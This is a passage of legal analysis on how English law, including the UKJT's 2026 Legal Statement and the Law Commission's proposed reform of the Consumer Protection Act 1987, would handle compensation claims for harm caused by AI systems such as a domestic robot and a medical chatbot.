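Green did not lead this project. Nicholas Paines QC, the Public Law Commissioner, spoke for it alongside David Bartos of the Scottish Law Commission in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. The work also began before she took office. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022) dates the first of its three consultation papers to November 2018. But Green was a Commissioner by the time the final report appeared, so she shared responsibility for it. The recommendation can be reconciled with her views, since her case for restraint concerned private law and this was mainly a system of safety regulation. It did, however, create new legal roles and duties,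 which went well beyond removing an obstacle.

A later public law project, the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), combined new rules with existing ones. It found that the law on drones was mostly fit for purpose and recommended specific changes, such as updating the law on hijacking to cover someone who seizes control of an aircraft remotely. For flights on which no remote pilot can intervene, it recommended transferring some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator. It left others unallocated because there were "too many unknowns".

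The Commission expects the existing rules on compensation to apply to air carriers that use autonomous aircraft. A carrier must pay for death or injury to passengers, and for damage to third parties, even if it was not at fault. An injured passenger therefore would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, which the infant's family may be unable to do. The Commission added that more might need to be done about product liability for aircraft that rely on AI.

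## Two answers to AI harm in 2026: existing law and a revised statute

In 2026 two bodies addressed questions that the Law Commission's AI paper had left open. In July the UKJT published a Legal Statement concluding that English courts can deal with most harm from AI by applying existing law. In October the Law Commission proposed changing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 so that people injured by defective software could claim compensation without proving that anyone had been careless. The two documents are consistent, because the UKJT was describing the law and the Commission wants to change one part of it. But an injured person's chance of compensation can depend heavily on which part of the law applies.

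### The UKJT's Legal Statement

The UKJT published the statement on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation in January and February, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It runs to 130 pages, covers only unintended harm, and does not bind any court. LawtechUK (2025), which created the taskforce, says legal statements are meant to show that the common law can respond to new technology. A finding that it could not would therefore have been surprising.

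Six barristers drafted the statement, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce lists Green among eight experts they consulted. She does not appear to have published anything on AI liability under her own name since she left the Commission. The nearest thing is a chapter by CMS, the law firm she advises, in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). CMS argues that the existing rules do not have to change and that the main challenge is applying them to new facts. That is close to Green's view of other technologies, but nothing confirms that she wrote the chapter.

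The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT sees much the same difficulties as the Law Commission did: unpredictable results, opaque reasoning and limited human control. Because AI has no legal personality, it cannot commit a legal wrong, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a wrong committed by an employee, including an employee who misuses AI.

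The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses that build, supply and use AI. These businesses can promise a level of performance, agree who will cover particular losses and limit what each owes. Someone with no contract will usually have to rely on the law of negligence.

### Who owes a duty, and what counts as careless

A radiologist owes patients the same duty of care whether or not they use AI. The company that made the radiologist's software may also owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The UKJT thinks the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) is less likely to owe a duty if the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use.

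The UKJT said that developers who send out updates to fix known dangers may be more likely to owe a duty. It relied on *Tulip Trading*, in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively maintained bitcoin software owed duties to its users. A&O Shearman saw a risk that developers would try to avoid liability by no longer fixing problems, but concluded that this was unlikely because leaving a known danger in place could itself be careless and would make a claim more likely.

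A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger" that somebody else misuses. The UKJT thought such cases would be rare and compared general-purpose AI to a kitchen knife, whose maker knows that some buyers may use it for violence. A&O Shearman doubted the comparison because misusing a powerful AI model could do far more damage than misusing a knife.

The next issue is whether the defendant took reasonable care. Courts judge professionals by what competent members of the profession do, so the standard will change as AI tools spread. A lawyer or doctor may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable system or failing to check its output. The UKJT added that they may be negligent for not using AI, and gave the example of a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system could have detected.

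### Proving the cause

A claimant must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The UKJT accepted that this may be difficult if nobody can reconstruct what an AI system did, but thought courts had ways to respond. Experts can rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. If a company failed to keep records, a judge can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

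Courts have also relaxed the test itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement added a discussion of "material contribution", which applies when several parties each breach a duty and together cause a single harm. The claimant can then succeed by showing that one party's breach materially contributed to it. This could help a patient injured by a diagnostic tool built by several careless companies.

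The UKJT's boldest example is *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), which concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had exposed them to it. Scientists could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, but the House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. CMS cites the case in Chambers as evidence that the common law can adapt, but notes that judges have confined *Fairchild* to cases with a single harmful agent and several possible sources. The family whose domestic robot injured an infant has a different problem. Nobody knows what went wrong inside one machine, so a court would have to extend *Fairchild* to help them.

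Even a careless defendant may escape liability if the harm is too remote or someone else's deliberate act intervenes. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that developers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the system was obviously dangerous, but are likely to be liable for harm the system causes when acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons concludes from the UKJT's statement that developers are more likely to be liable as systems need less human input. But the UKJT also acknowledged that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. As users do less, the developer becomes the obvious defendant, but it becomes harder to prove that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

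### Liability without fault and false statements

Some organisations owe duties they cannot delegate, such as an NHS trust's duty to keep its patients safe. If a diagnostic tool from an outside company injures a patient, the UKJT thinks the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The trust could seek a contribution from the developer. This is a good answer to much of the Commission's hospital example, since the patient would not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. It does not help the infant, whose parents bought the robot themselves.

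False statements by chatbots raise a separate problem because the law on misstatement requires a person or company to have made or adopted the statement. The UKJT thinks a court will probably hold a business responsible for a chatbot that it presents as speaking for it. A clear warning that nobody has checked the answers makes the business less likely to be held responsible. Deceit also requires a human who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. That person need not have read the message, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting up or deploying the system. Liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant "participated in, or authorised" the publication.

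Mary Young of the law firm Kingsley Napley was less confident about misstatement. According to the New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026), she argued that the traditional principles are hard to apply to models such as ChatGPT, because claimants must find a way to attribute the model's words to a developer, operator or business.

### How far the UKJT's conclusion goes

Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafters, said that providing remedies for AI harm "does not require a new liability regime", according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. He told the Law Gazette that the drafters had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". Their statement is therefore evidence that courts can decide these cases, but not an argument that the results will always be satisfactory.

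Lavy acknowledged that consultees had asked about liability gaps: someone may deploy AI reasonably and still cause harm, the Consumer Protection Act does not cover pure software, and causation may be hard to prove. He thought the causation gap was more theoretical than real. He also pointed out that in practice "there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", whom the victim can usually sue. Suing the user works well when the user is a hospital or a bank, but less well in the robot case, where the infant's own family decided to use AI.

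### Is software a product?

People can also claim compensation for injuries and some property damage under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not require proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act defines "product" as goods or electricity, including components of other products. A robot and the software inside it qualify, but software supplied on its own probably does not.

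The doubt comes mainly from cases on other laws. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), the Court of Appeal took the view that software was not "goods" under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, but treated software supplied on a disk differently. It later held in *Computer Associates v Software Incubator* that software was not goods under separate regulations. CMS adds that companies supply most AI as an online service, which is even further from the ordinary meaning of goods.

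Someone injured by a program on a disk may have a claim without proving fault, while someone injured by the same program after downloading it probably does not. This rather arbitrary result comes from applying a rule designed for tangible things to their digital equivalents, as happened with the possession of electronic trade documents. Because the definition is in a statute, judges can interpret it but cannot replace it.

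The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) covers whether the definition of a product should include software supplied without any physical medium. The Commission published its consultation paper on 8 October 2026 and will accept responses until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes that the Act should cover software and AI systems however they reach the user, as well as design features of social media and other online platforms.

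The Law Commission would also let claimants sue online marketplaces, businesses that store and ship goods for sellers, and UK representatives of producers. This matters if the developer is abroad or hard to identify. The proposals would allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data and create a new framework for psychiatric harm, which is particularly relevant to chatbots because they can injure people without physical contact.

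Finally, the Commission proposes a clearer test for defect and, for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", a rebuttable presumption and a "risk-sharing mechanism". Under the presumption, the court would assume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. This would shift some of the burden of explaining an opaque system to the defendant, often the company that built it.

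### The robot and the chatbot

The proposals would make less difference in the robot case than in a chatbot case. The infant's family can already sue under the 1987 Act without showing that the makers were careless. They have a strong argument that people are entitled to expect a cleaning robot not to injure infants, and they may not have to explain what was wrong with the robot. But the Commission found that the few reported cases under the Act suggest claimants may have serious difficulty proving defect and causation when the technology is complex. The presumption could help the family if nobody can tell from the robot's records what happened.

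Suppose a company's online chatbot, which answers questions about medicines, tells a woman that two drugs are safe to take together, and the combination damages her liver. She probably has no claim under the 1987 Act, because the chatbot is not a physical product. Leaving aside any contract, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless in building, testing or supervising the chatbot, and that this carelessness caused her injury. Her case is reasonably strong if the company designed the chatbot to give medical information. She would find it much harder to sue the developer of the underlying foundation model.

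| Claimant | What they must prove now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Infant's family | The robot was defective and the defect caused the injury | A court could presume the defect if evidence was exceptionally hard to obtain |
| Chatbot user | The company owed a duty and carelessly caused foreseeable harm | The user could rely on a defect instead of carelessness, with the same presumption available |

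The woman would still have to show that the defect caused her injury. She and the company might also dispute what counts as a defect, since most people know that chatbots make mistakes. A court would have to decide how often a medical chatbot may be wrong, and about what, before it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company would probably cite any warnings it had given.

Both claimants could also face the "development risks" defence, which protects a producer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. CMS calls the defence very limited, but the robot's makers would still have good reason to raise it because they had found nothing in their tests. The Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so the family could still lose.

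### Objections to relying on the courts

The UKJT's analysis has had little testing in court. The UKJT accepted that negligence does not appear to have been applied to AI failures so far, and Lavy said that certainty about causation might have to wait for decided cases. Those cases need claimants to bring them, and a company that expects to lose can settle, which compensates the claimant but sets no precedent for later claims.

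Expense makes this worse, because a bank hoping to recover a large trading loss might pay experts to rerun an AI system, but a family with a modest claim might not. The courts could therefore develop the law faster for commercial disputes than for personal injuries.

A court also normally decides who pays after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying encourages companies to be careful, but only if they can predict when they will be liable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, puts more weight on prevention. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to Rijo's *UK government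 faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

The committee's strongest criticism here is that large developers can pass liability to deployers, who often have less money and are less able to find or prevent the fault. This is possible partly because, on the UKJT's analysis, businesses can allocate risk by contract and foundation model developers will often owe no duty to people further down the chain. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to customers but unable to recover the money from suppliers. The government had recognised the problem in 2024, when, according to Pinsent Masons, it said that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand.

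Much of the committee's evidence concerned harms that the UKJT did not examine. The committee discussed the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, for example, whereas the Legal Statement excludes data protection and public authorities' use of AI. The committee's report therefore shows that negligence covers only part of the problem, but not that the UKJT misread the law of negligence.

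The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view about redress in its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry. Its report of 18 November listed "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee suggested that the country might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights with remedies, alongside more targeted legislation, and thought that no single approach would be enough.

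### Speed, certainty and the government's position

The main defence of legal statements is that they provide guidance before cases reach the courts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the UKJT, said that this one would offer "much needed certainty and predictability". The group set up its AI subcommittee in December 2024 and published its conclusions 19 months later. Osborne Clarke expects the Commission to publish its final report on product liability in October 2027. CMS estimates that legislation takes about 18 months after a Commission report, so a new Act would come in 2029 at the earliest. English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements, so this one may influence the law before Parliament acts.

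But certainty does not always help the injured person. A statement that a foundation model developer is unlikely to be liable helps the developer decide how much insurance to buy, but the claimant may learn from it only that there is no point in suing.

Whittaker, one of the eight consulted experts, also sees the statement as evidence that English law can adapt without "hasty or prescriptive legislation". The European Union's experience lends some support to caution, since it proposed a directive on AI liability and later dropped it. Green made a related argument to peers in 2024, when she warned that a statutory definition of digital assets would soon be out of date. The 1987 Act shows the danger, because Parliament wrote its definition for physical goods and it now excludes much of the software people use. But waiting for the courts also has limits, since correcting the definition will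 probably take another statute. The Commission hopes to avoid repeating the mistake with a definition it calls "future-proof".

The government has not committed to general legislation on AI liability. CMS reported in May 2026 that there were no plans for an overarching AI statute, and the human rights committee, which called for one in its report, gave ministers until mid-November to respond. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government made a narrower promise in the October budget, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's product liability review. Ministers had not said whether they were considering a right for victims to sue, statutory duties on software companies, or both.
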